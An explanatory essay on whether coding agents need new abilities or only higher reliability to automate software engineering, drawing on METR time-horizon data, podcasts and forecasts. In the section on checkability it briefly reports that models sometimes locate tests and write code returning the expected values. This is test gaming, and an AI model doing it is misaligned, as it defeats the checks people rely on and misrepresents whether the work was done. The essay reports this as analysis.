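# Does automating software engineering need new AI capabilities, or only more reliable agents?

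## What coding agents do, and how reliability differs from capability

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. It reads and edits files, runs programs and tests, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs, add features and restructure old code, sometimes on work that would take a person a day or more. The agents sometimes fail, and they do better on some kinds of work than others. Researchers disagree about what agents still need before they can fully automate software engineering. Some think agents can already do nearly everything the job involves and only need to do it more reliably. Others think the job requires abilities that current agents lack.

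*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR, the nonprofit behind that research, asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 agents finished, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

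### How a coding agent works

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes the loop inside Codex, the company's coding agent. Suppose a programmer asks Codex to fix a login page that accepts an empty password. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into a single text, the prompt. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. With the file list in the prompt, the model may request to open the login code, then to change a line, then to run the tests. The loop ends when the model writes a message without requesting another tool. A single user request can set off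 hundreds of tool calls. Because each call lengthens the prompt, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version when the prompt gets too long.

Lecture slides from UT Austin divide each step an agent takes among three layers of software. The model chooses the step, the harness checks it against the rules and passes it on, and the operating system runs it. The result, such as "2 failed, 14 passed", then goes back into the prompt. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also notes. The choice of harness can shift a score by several points. In *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 solved 43.5% of 284 engineering tasks in OpenAI's own harness and 38.0% in a minimal one that offered only a command line, although the margins of error (about three points either way) just overlap.

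Running the same agent twice on the same task can produce two different results. The model draws each piece of its text at random from a probability distribution, so one run may open the right file first and another may start elsewhere and never open it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned off this random drawing wherever the model's settings allowed, but outcomes still varied; they point to tiny numerical differences in the servers' calculations. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines two other possible causes, vague instructions and changes of plan between runs, in agents that operate a computer.

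### What engineers do besides writing code

Before anyone writes code, someone has to decide what to build, which means finding out what users need and what is worth the cost. Engineers then design the program, deciding how to divide it into parts, what data to keep, and which future changes to make easy. Colleagues review each change before it is added to the program. Once the software is in use, engineers operate it, which includes watching for faults and restoring service after an outage. They also maintain it, often for many years and long after the people who wrote it have left.

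MIT's *Can AI really code?* (July 2025), an article about a study by Alex Gu, Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues, describes software engineering tasks ranging from moving millions of lines of code from the old language COBOL into Java to summarizing a project's history for a new teammate. Solar-Lezama complains that popular accounts reduce the profession to "the undergrad programming part", in which a programmer implements a small function from a given specification. Some of the article's remarks on what models cannot do are now out of date, but its list of tasks still holds. Raghavendra and colleagues similarly worry that developers who focus on benchmarks for bug fixes and new features may produce agents that are excellent "patchers" but poor "engineers". Their own tasks are answering questions about a large codebase, writing tests, and restructuring code without changing what it does.

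These kinds of work differ in how easy they are to check. A task is verifiable if a program can check its result, for example by running tests. The login bug is verifiable, since a test can submit an empty password and check whether the page refuses it. No test can settle today whether a design will still be easy to change in three years. Much engineering is only partly verifiable. After a restructuring, tests can confirm that the software still behaves as before, but not that the new structure is cleaner. To judge that, Raghavendra and colleagues had a language model grade the code against checklists from experienced engineers. Verifiability also matters for training. Developers have made much of their recent progress in coding with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for each success. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply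 where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

Full automation here means that agents do all the work of a software engineering team and no person checks or steers individual tasks. A customer may still ask for a product and complain about it afterwards. This standard is much stricter than usefulness. A programmer who reads an agent's output before it takes effect catches many of the errors, and Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to this arrangement. Without the programmer, every error goes through. They observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

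### Two agents with the same average

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, which it shows by succeeding at least once in many attempts. Reliability is how often the agent succeeds at a task it is able to do. Researchers track the two with a pair of measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds; the other, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has probability p of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

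pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. The chance that it succeeds on all three of three attempts (pass^3) is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. The chance that it succeeds on at least one of them (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 98%.

For a set of tasks, one calculates the figure for each task and then takes the average. The order of these steps matters a lot. For example, agent A might always solve five of ten tasks and never solve the other five, while agent B solves each of the ten half the time. Both have an average success rate of 50%.

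| | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, pass@k | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent A, pass^k | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B, pass@k | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| Agent B, pass^k | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |

Agent B can do every task on the list but needs to be more reliable, while Agent A is perfectly reliable at the tasks it can do but needs to be able to do more. The average alone doesn't show which agent is which, and Rabanser and colleagues criticize benchmarks that publish a single accuracy figure for this reason. Raising the average to the tenth power doesn't help, because it gives 0.1% for both agents, which is wrong for A by a factor of about 500.

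Retrying can make agent B more reliable, but it doesn't help agent A. If a task has tests good enough to reject bad attempts, the user can run B repeatedly until the tests pass, which takes two attempts on average. Where no automatic check exists, the user has to read B's attempts and pick one, or accept a 50% chance that a single attempt fails.

Real agents are mixtures of the two. On the engineering tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which are set in codebases unfamiliar to the agent, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. These rates are similar, but the two models differed more in consistency. Over five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and every time on only 9, while GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 and every time on 15. GPT-6 Astra is closer to agent A, since it solved fewer tasks but solved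 them more consistently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that tasks near the limit of an older model's range, that of GPT-5, split almost evenly between those it always solved, those it never solved and those it sometimes solved.

In practice, the two kinds of failure are harder to tell apart than in the example. "Never" only means "never in the attempts so far". An agent with a one-in-five chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and five runs is a typical number. An agent that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts counts as capable under the definition, though no engineering team would notice the difference between it and an incapable one. Constant failure can also be caused by a faulty test. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken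 task. For instance, an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench found tests that check for a script in a particular location when the instructions never mention one.

Consistency can also cause confusion, because an agent can be consistently wrong. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) uses the term "silent semantic failure" for an agent that returns the same confident, incorrect fix on every run. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcomes by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, which gives agent A a perfect score of 1 and agent B a score of 0, even though they solve the same number of tasks. Their definition of reliability also includes how well an agent copes with reworded instructions and whether it can tell when it has probably failed. They found that reliability in this broader sense improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, but they measured it on general-assistant and customer-service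 tasks, so the finding is only indirect evidence about software engineering.

### The two views and the position between them

The reliability view is that steady gains in reliability are enough to automate software engineering. On this view, present agents are mostly like agent B in the example. People who hold it predict that an agent with enough attempts will succeed at least occasionally on any kind of engineering work, including design and maintenance. They expect most failures to occur in some runs and not others, and the failure rate to fall smoothly with each generation of models. On this account, pass@k is already close to 100% across the profession and pass^k is rising towards it.

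The new-capabilities view is that full automation needs abilities that present agents lack and that more of the same training will not supply. On this view, agents are like agent A in that they fail at some class of tasks however often they try. People who hold this view predict that later generations of agents will keep failing at those tasks even as their success on other work approaches 100%, but they disagree about which tasks those are.

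The words "more of the same training will not supply" are important because agents can lack a capability that more of the same training would provide. Suppose every agent today fails at some task, and next year's agents, trained in the same way on more examples, can do it. Then today's agents lacked a capability, contrary to the reliability view, but providing it took no breakthrough, contrary to the new-capabilities view. A list of things agents cannot do at present therefore does little to settle which view is right. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, accuses sceptics of confusing being worse at something with improving slowly at it, and thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. The distinction is sound whether or not that estimate is right. Both views are compatible with agents being poor at design in 2026, but they disagree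 about whether agents will still be poor at it after several more rounds of the same training.

A middle position is that coding agents lack only reliability, but each further gain in it takes as much work as the last. The argument comes from self-driving cars. Andrej Karpathy, who led that work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, made it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Engineers count reliability in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. In Karpathy's words, "Every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works nine times out of ten has reached only the first nine. By his own rough estimate, Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. If coding agents improved at that pace, going from 90% to 99.99% would take between five and seven and a half years,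 even if they needed no new abilities. Karpathy does not fully hold this position, since he also thinks agents lack some abilities, such as remembering what someone has told them.

Under both the middle position and the reliability view, failures become rarer on every kind of task. The two views differ on how much work this takes. If each added nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes as much work as the one before, an agent can pass 90% early and still be years from being reliable enough that a company would stop checking its work.

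## Arguments that better reliability is enough

### Where the "nines" claim came from

Sholto Douglas, who was then working on Google's Gemini models, gave an early version of the reliability argument in a 2024 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that AI agents had not taken off because models could not keep at one task for hours or weeks. Douglas disagreed and said the problem was a lack of "nines of reliability". An agent has to complete many steps in a row, so even a modest failure rate per step makes most long tasks fail. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten in a row about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes them about 90% of the time. Douglas thought the next size of model might add the extra nine, in which case useful agents would appear quite suddenly.

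Patel objected that long tasks are difficult precisely because failures pile up over many steps. Douglas agreed, but traced the problem to the success rate on each short step rather than to a separate skill of working for a long time. Much of the reliability view depends on long tasks being only chains of short ones, because an agent that can do the short ones would then need no further ability to do the long ones.

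The three also discussed how benchmarks can make an old ability look new. Suppose a model solves a coding problem once in a thousand attempts, its successor once in a hundred, and the next model once in ten. A benchmark that gives each model one attempt will show almost no success for the first two models, then an apparent breakthrough with the third. Bricken said that in such cases the ability "was kind of there to begin with".

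A year later Douglas had moved to Anthropic and changed his mind. In the 2025 follow-up, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel asked whether the extra nines of reliability were still what kept agents from doing a full day's work. Douglas replied that reliability was "probably not what's limiting them". He now named a lack of context and trouble with complex changes across many files and with vague tasks that take a lot of discovery. He said agents did well with a good feedback loop and struggled without one. Bricken disagreed: "I still think that it's the nines of reliability." He thought models could already do much more than most users assumed, with good prompts and the right tools.

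Between the two interviews, reinforcement learning had started to work well on language models. Douglas said it could now produce expert-level reliability, though this had been conclusively shown only in competitive programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. He saw nothing in the method that would stop it from teaching a model new things, given enough computing power and a clean reward. He now thought that agents lacked some abilities but that more of the same training would supply them, so he still did not share the new-capabilities view.

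### Extrapolating from past progress

The most widely repeated argument for the reliability view today is based on the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would pass a working month (about 170 hours) in under ten months and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in under two years.

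An agent that fails half the time automates very little, so the argument needs a second premise, that models a few generations from now will almost always complete the tasks that today's models complete half the time. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, wrote that "today's 50% task is tomorrow's 80% task". If both premises continue to hold, agents will reliably complete month-long projects within a few years without anyone inventing a new method.

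Some writers accept this kind of reasoning outright. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates to AI systems that fully take over the work of improving AI, possibly in less than a year, and writes that "there are no clear bottlenecks in the way." In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line and conclude that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, will likely arrive by the end of 2027. Both are writing about AI research, which takes more than software engineering, so they claim more than the reliability view needs. Neither relies on the distinction between reliability and capability, since they expect the trend to supply whatever is missing.

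Both also rely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a bottleneck is near.

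METR's time horizon trend holds up fairly well. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks, the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

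However, the same proportional increase in task length does not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, but it casts less doubt on the progress since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

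A stronger objection is that the trend comes from benchmarks, and real work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that the gap is growing.

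The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The internal records cover research tasks, a few of which may have been impossible for anyone, and Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of model ability instead of measuring them. OpenAI's internal success rate on tasks of two to four hours also doubled in seven months. So the reply casts more doubt on the extrapolated pace of improvement than on whether improvement will continue.

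OpenAI's figures raise a problem for the idea that long tasks are just chains of short steps. If an agent completes nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, chaining alone would suggest that it completes well over 80% of 12-minute tasks, the rate in Naam's figures. If both numbers describe the same kind of work, agents must be failing many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as missing context or an unclear goal. Even if agents lack only reliability, it is unclear how quickly they can gain it. The software trainer Jason Gorman (2026) argues in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, as Karpathy does, that each added nine of reliability (going from 90% to 99%, for example) is as hard as the last.

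### How the forecasts have done

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on January 14 of that year. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress looked faster than that, so Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

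Cotra withdrew the forecast seven weeks later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR had measured the time horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. This estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to test the model. Cotra put more weight on the individual results. Of the 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved four reliably, ten some of the time, and five never. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026.

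The 27 hours that METR reported in November is much closer to the January forecast of 24 hours than to Cotra's revised forecast of 100. The revision may have been too high, but the November figure can't settle that, because METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the test, while Cotra's 100 hours referred to tasks like those in the old set. She had also doubted that METR could build enough new tasks like the old ones to measure a 100-hour horizon.

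Other forecasts have more often been too cautious. In 2025 Douglas predicted that within a year agents would do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of competent independent work. The 12-hour measurement supports this, at least at a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of the training budget that companies could no longer multiply their spending on it. As of November 2026, METR's doubling time was still about 3.5 months, the post's starting figure. The model that Lifland and colleagues used in August gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's report in November. People who have just been surprised are more likely to write about their errors, so these cases may overstate how often forecasters are too cautious.

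These forecasts are mostly about tasks that a program can check, and progress elsewhere may have been slower. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: a general index built from many benchmarks, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked which best predicted the later data. On the first three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as older models. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so although the study shows that progress sped up, the exact amount is uncertain.

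WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their training on such conditions. There were also few early results, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Progress was still fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks models could complete, measured by how long they would take people, doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes in June 2023 to 38 hours in February 2026. The human times were themselves estimated by a language model.

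Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have focused their training on these fields, and a program can easily check the answers. Progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. This matters for software engineering because the job includes both kinds of work.

### Software is easy to check

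According to the checkability argument, reinforcement learning raises an agent's success rate wherever a program can check whether the agent succeeded, and programs can do this for a large part of software engineering. Developers can therefore keep producing new tasks and rewarding success on them until agents rarely fail. When Patel asked in 2025 why models had improved so much faster at software than at other work, Douglas said part of the reason was that "software engineering is very verifiable".

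Reinforcement learning needs an agent that already succeeds occasionally, because an agent that always fails earns no reward to learn from. This fits the reliability view well if current agents can complete nearly every engineering task at least occasionally, since training can then reward those successes. For any kind of work at which agents never succeed, companies first have to find easier versions of it or another way to get the agent started.

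However, models can pass tests without doing the work. Douglas pointed out in the same interview that they sometimes find the tests and write code that just returns the expected values. Developers can hide the tests or write better ones, so this is more a nuisance than a fundamental limit. A larger difficulty is that no test covers some parts of engineering, such as design. Evidence from work that is harder to check is less encouraging. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization sets for its employees. METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people.

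On the reliability view, agents' current low scores matter less than how fast they are improving. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 piece from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives one estimate of the pace. It was written by a researcher who runs large automated projects, and it reports that agents have poor "taste" and "judgment" in many fields and that these are improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities. The researcher suggests this is because judgment carries over poorly between fields. Outside the fields where companies do a lot of reinforcement learning, judgment improves mainly through pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, and progress there is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall. This is one researcher's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, agents need more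 time to acquire judgment, but not a breakthrough.

Patel raised a related worry in both halves of the 2025 interview, that companies might have to build special training for every skill, which could take a decade. His test case was filing a tax return. Douglas did not expect agents to do this dependably by May 2026, but thought one person-month of work at an AI company would solve it "if someone cares about it". To Patel, that sounded like a system that could do only what it had been trained to do. The worry is smaller for software engineering than for taxes because companies care a lot about software engineering. But the profession has hundreds of specialties, each with its own tools and habits. If skill does not carry over between them, progress will depend on how fast companies can build training for each one.

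### Catching errors instead of preventing them

Human engineers often make mistakes, but companies still produce dependable software because tests and colleagues catch most of the mistakes before customers see them. The error-catching argument is that agents can do the same. They can write tests, review one another's code and try again when something fails, more cheaply and persistently than people can. The finished product can then be reliable even if individual attempts are not.

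The best evidence that better reliability is enough comes from a Redwood Research piece. The author asks an agent to build a set of tests first and then to keep improving the program against them. Mistakes rarely ruin the work, because the agent sees a failing test and repairs the code. On two projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work almost on their own. The author estimates that, on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, agents already had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years by March 2026. That is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while the author had expected it to be about four times as long. In its strongest form, the author's argument is that "error recovery allows for infinite time horizon", meaning that an agent that always notices and repairs its mistakes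 can keep working indefinitely.

The author also compares tasks an agent can check for itself as it works, tasks only its trainers can check, and tasks nobody can easily check. Agents do much better on tasks they can check themselves, while the difference between the other two kinds is smaller. If this is right, being able to test their work as they do it has helped agents more than training rewards have. That supports the error-catching argument but weakens the checkability argument, because training on checkable tasks would not by itself make agents good at tasks they can't check for themselves.

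Dividing the work could extend the same approach to very large projects. Cotra observes that most large software projects are collections of shorter tasks, which is why companies can give them to teams. Once agents can consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers, splitting a project into pieces and keeping records, while others do the pieces. No single agent would then need to be able to do a year-long task. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that task lists do not capture. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. She still expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of projects.

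All of this depends on the checks finding the errors, and they found too few even in the favorable conditions of the Redwood projects. The author expected that by the end of 2026 agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. Agents that test and repair their own work would then complete enormous projects about half the time, but still fail one time in ten on tasks that take a person about a day. The two large projects also needed an hour or two of written guidance at the start. Under full automation, no person could give the occasional reminders they also needed to keep going, put the important goals first and clean up the code.

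Agents can also fail without anyone noticing. *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (Gorman, 2026) examines claims that agents have built complex software over hours or days with no help. It reports that agents that really did work alone had usually not done the work reliably. Gorman relies on mutation testing, in which a programmer plants small faults in the code to see whether the tests catch them. If the tests still pass, they would also miss real faults of the same kind. Retrying does not solve this, because an agent has no reason to retry when its tests pass. Better tests would help, and agents can write them, but an agent that has misunderstood what the software is for is likely to build the same misunderstanding into its tests.

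Some damage does not show up as an error. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (2026) describes evidence that agents working unattended gradually make a healthy codebase unmaintainable. The evidence comes from the SlopCodeBench benchmark and a failed experiment at Horthy's company, HumanLayer. Each change may pass every test while making the next change a little harder. To prevent this, a reviewer has to reject working code that will cause trouble later. An agent can do this only if it has the judgment that Redwood Research found to be improving slowly.

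## Arguments that agents lack abilities engineers need

People who doubt that more reliable agents would be enough most often name three abilities that agents lack: learning on the job, deciding what to build, and judging work when feedback comes late or not at all. The dispute over each is mostly about whether more of the same training will supply it.

### Learning on the job

An engineer who has worked on a program for years knows many things about it that nobody wrote down. For example, she may know that a large customer's accountants depend on an odd rounding rule in the billing code. A new colleague would learn this within a few months. A coding agent can also learn it during a session, but the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) do not change, so the next session starts from the same weights plus any notes left from the last one.

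Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from early 2026, explains why companies do not keep adjusting a model's weights after release. A network trained on new material tends to lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Companies can limit the loss by mixing old material with the new. They can also freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights, but this works for small updates, not large new skills.

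The programmer Edward Yang, in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (ezyang's blog, January 2026), imagines a very senior engineer newly hired by a large company to lead a project lasting several years. The engineer would start by reading code and documents, talking to people, shadowing the staff who handle outages, and taking on a few small tasks, rather than writing code right away. Yang considers three ways to bring an agent to the same point. Someone could write down all the background it needs, but would have to do this again for every project. Someone could teach the agent to find the background itself, though it might have to talk to people to get all of it. Or the agent could learn on the job as people do, but this could take as long as it takes them, because they learn to release features by releasing them.

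Patel made a popular version of the argument in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) and repeated it in August 2026 in the podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He compares an agent that relies on notes to a series of saxophone students. Each student tries the instrument once, writes down what she learned and leaves, and the next reads the notes before her own first attempt. However many students take part, none of them will play well on her first try. Patel had the same problem when he wrote essays with a model. Its suggestions became useful after he had corrected several paragraphs, but by the end of the session it had lost what it learned from the corrections.

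An agent that has no information about why a rounding rule exists may "correct" it on every attempt, and the tests will pass unless one covers that rule. More reliability would not fix this, and neither would running the agent ten times, because every run would lack the same information.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply appears alongside Patel's June essay, thinks the difference between people and models is one of degree. He says people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own results and need more examples, he says, but they are improving at both. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls the problem "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He expects longer prompts and better retrieval of past work to produce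 something that looks just like learning. By a model's estimate, everything on his newsletter comes to about 500,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), which would already fit into some models' prompts. *Prosaic Continual Learning* also proposes using long prompts, good summaries and detailed documentation instead of changing the weights.

These replies are more convincing for software than for the saxophone, because much of what an engineer learns about a project is facts that can be written in a file. Patel himself wrote in June 2025 that text summaries would be brittle in other fields, but he made an exception for software because the work is mostly text. He added that even in software, Anthropic's Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. That looks like a problem better notes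 could solve. Notes may help less with skills people acquire through practice, such as a feel for which parts of a system are fragile.

Greenblatt also argued in 2025 that the inability to learn on the job was not yet holding coding agents back, because they could not match a person given three hours and usually failed because they were confused or poor at working as agents. Agents have since passed three hours on METR's tasks, so a lack of background knowledge may now explain a larger share of their failures.

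Yang expects METR's time-horizon trend to break once agents need more background than the software around them can supply. The trend continued through November 2026, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction. A researcher who helped create the measure wrote for METR in January 2026 that its tasks differ from real work partly because they are isolated and require no earlier knowledge of a codebase. The break Yang predicts could therefore already have happened in company codebases without appearing in METR's figures.

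People who agree that models will have to learn on the job disagree about when they will. Douglas predicted that the problem would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that it would be solved by 2032. A contributor to the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast from April 2025, replied that the end of 2028 was more likely, because AI systems would by then be speeding up AI research. The contributor expected companies to get there gradually, retraining their models on recent work every week and later every day. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume. In August 2026, Patel still described learning on the job as yet to come.

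### Deciding what to build

In the 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks divided the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as an awkward programming language or a slow computer. Essential difficulties come from the problem itself, such as what the program has to do and how its many rules fit together. Brooks thought the hardest part was deciding exactly what to build. He also argued that even if better tools removed every accidental difficulty, they would not make a team ten times as productive unless those difficulties took up more than nine-tenths of the work. If they took up half, the team could at most double its output.

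Brooks's argument helps explain why a company may gain much less from coding agents than their speed at writing code suggests. It does not show that agents will be unable to do the essential part, because Brooks was writing about tools for people who would still make the decisions, and full automation means that agents make those too.

Yang gives a more direct reason to think agents fall short. Suppose someone asks an agent for a command-line calculator. If they want a quick script, a test suite, crash reporting and usage tracking would annoy them. If they plan to release it to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. Crash reporting might be excessive for a calculator but essential for a more complicated program. Collecting usage data could be fine in a company's internal tool but completely inappropriate in a free program that runs only on the user's computer. A senior engineer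 works out which case applies and does the necessary work without being told. Companies build assistants mainly to follow instructions, so an assistant may do exactly what the user asked and still leave out something the project needs.

An agent can be perfectly reliable at carrying out requests and still fail to notice when a request leaves out something important. Given such a request, an agent that correctly does what it is asked 99.9% of the time will almost always produce the wrong program.

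However, the fault may lie more in what companies ask of agents than in what agents can do. Yang points out that a user would be surprised if a coding agent began asking about partner teams and the company's priorities for the next six months. A model might be able to ask good questions but have learned not to. Companies could change this with different instructions and training, without a breakthrough. Even under full automation, a customer could still explain what they want, so an agent would not have to guess everything.

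A stronger argument is that large projects need someone to decide whose wishes count when customers, managers and other teams want different things and change their minds. That person may find out only much later whether the choice was right. Existing tests hardly measure this ability. The METR researcher notes that the organization's tasks are self-contained, although most projects that take people months require collaboration, and that none involves a conversation with a person. It is therefore unclear whether an agent with a time horizon of three years could do an engineer's job entirely alone, or only with the guidance a manager normally gives.

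### Judgment when feedback is slow or absent

Engineers often choose between designs years before they learn which was better. They learn to choose well partly by seeing the results of earlier choices. The argument that agents will not acquire this judgment is based on how companies train them. Patel noted in the June 2025 essay that in reinforcement learning on a two-hour task, the model must do two hours of work before anyone can tell whether it has earned a reward. For a design decision, the wait could be three years, and by then so much else would have changed that it would be hard to tell what caused the result.

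Benchmarks may hide the problem, because if a program can grade a task, a company can also train a model on tasks like it. The METR researcher concludes that a benchmark can avoid overstating real-world performance only if its tasks are more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training, which is hard to achieve. Fast progress on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence against the new-capabilities view, because people who hold that view also expect fast progress on anything a program can grade. But if they dismiss every ability that someone manages to measure, no result could count against their view.

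Some early evidence from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents can check their score at any time, suggests that agents depend on feedback more than people do. In *Timelines Forecast*, the background paper for AI 2027 (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch point out that human experts checked their score 3.4 times an hour, while the agents checked 25 or 37 times an hour, depending on the setup. The agents earned a substantial part of their scores by adjusting starting values and seeing what helped, which works badly when no score is available. However, these agents are now nearly two years out of date, and checking often is sensible when it has no downside.

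The problem is less serious if agents are behind on hard-to-check work but still improving at it. To estimate how far behind they were, Jurkovic used METR's division of its tasks into messier and less messy ones. Messier tasks have more of the complications of real work, such as a lack of feedback. On tasks of less than an hour, the best model of February 2025 succeeded about 60% of the time on the messier ones, a level models had passed on the less messy ones 15 months earlier. On tasks of more than an hour, the delay was about seven months, but that figure rests on very few successes because the success rate was only around 10%. These results fit Todd's view that progress on hard-to-check work is delayed by a year or two. However, a delay in 2025 does not guarantee that models will catch up, and the messier tasks were not uncheckable, since METR could score all of them.

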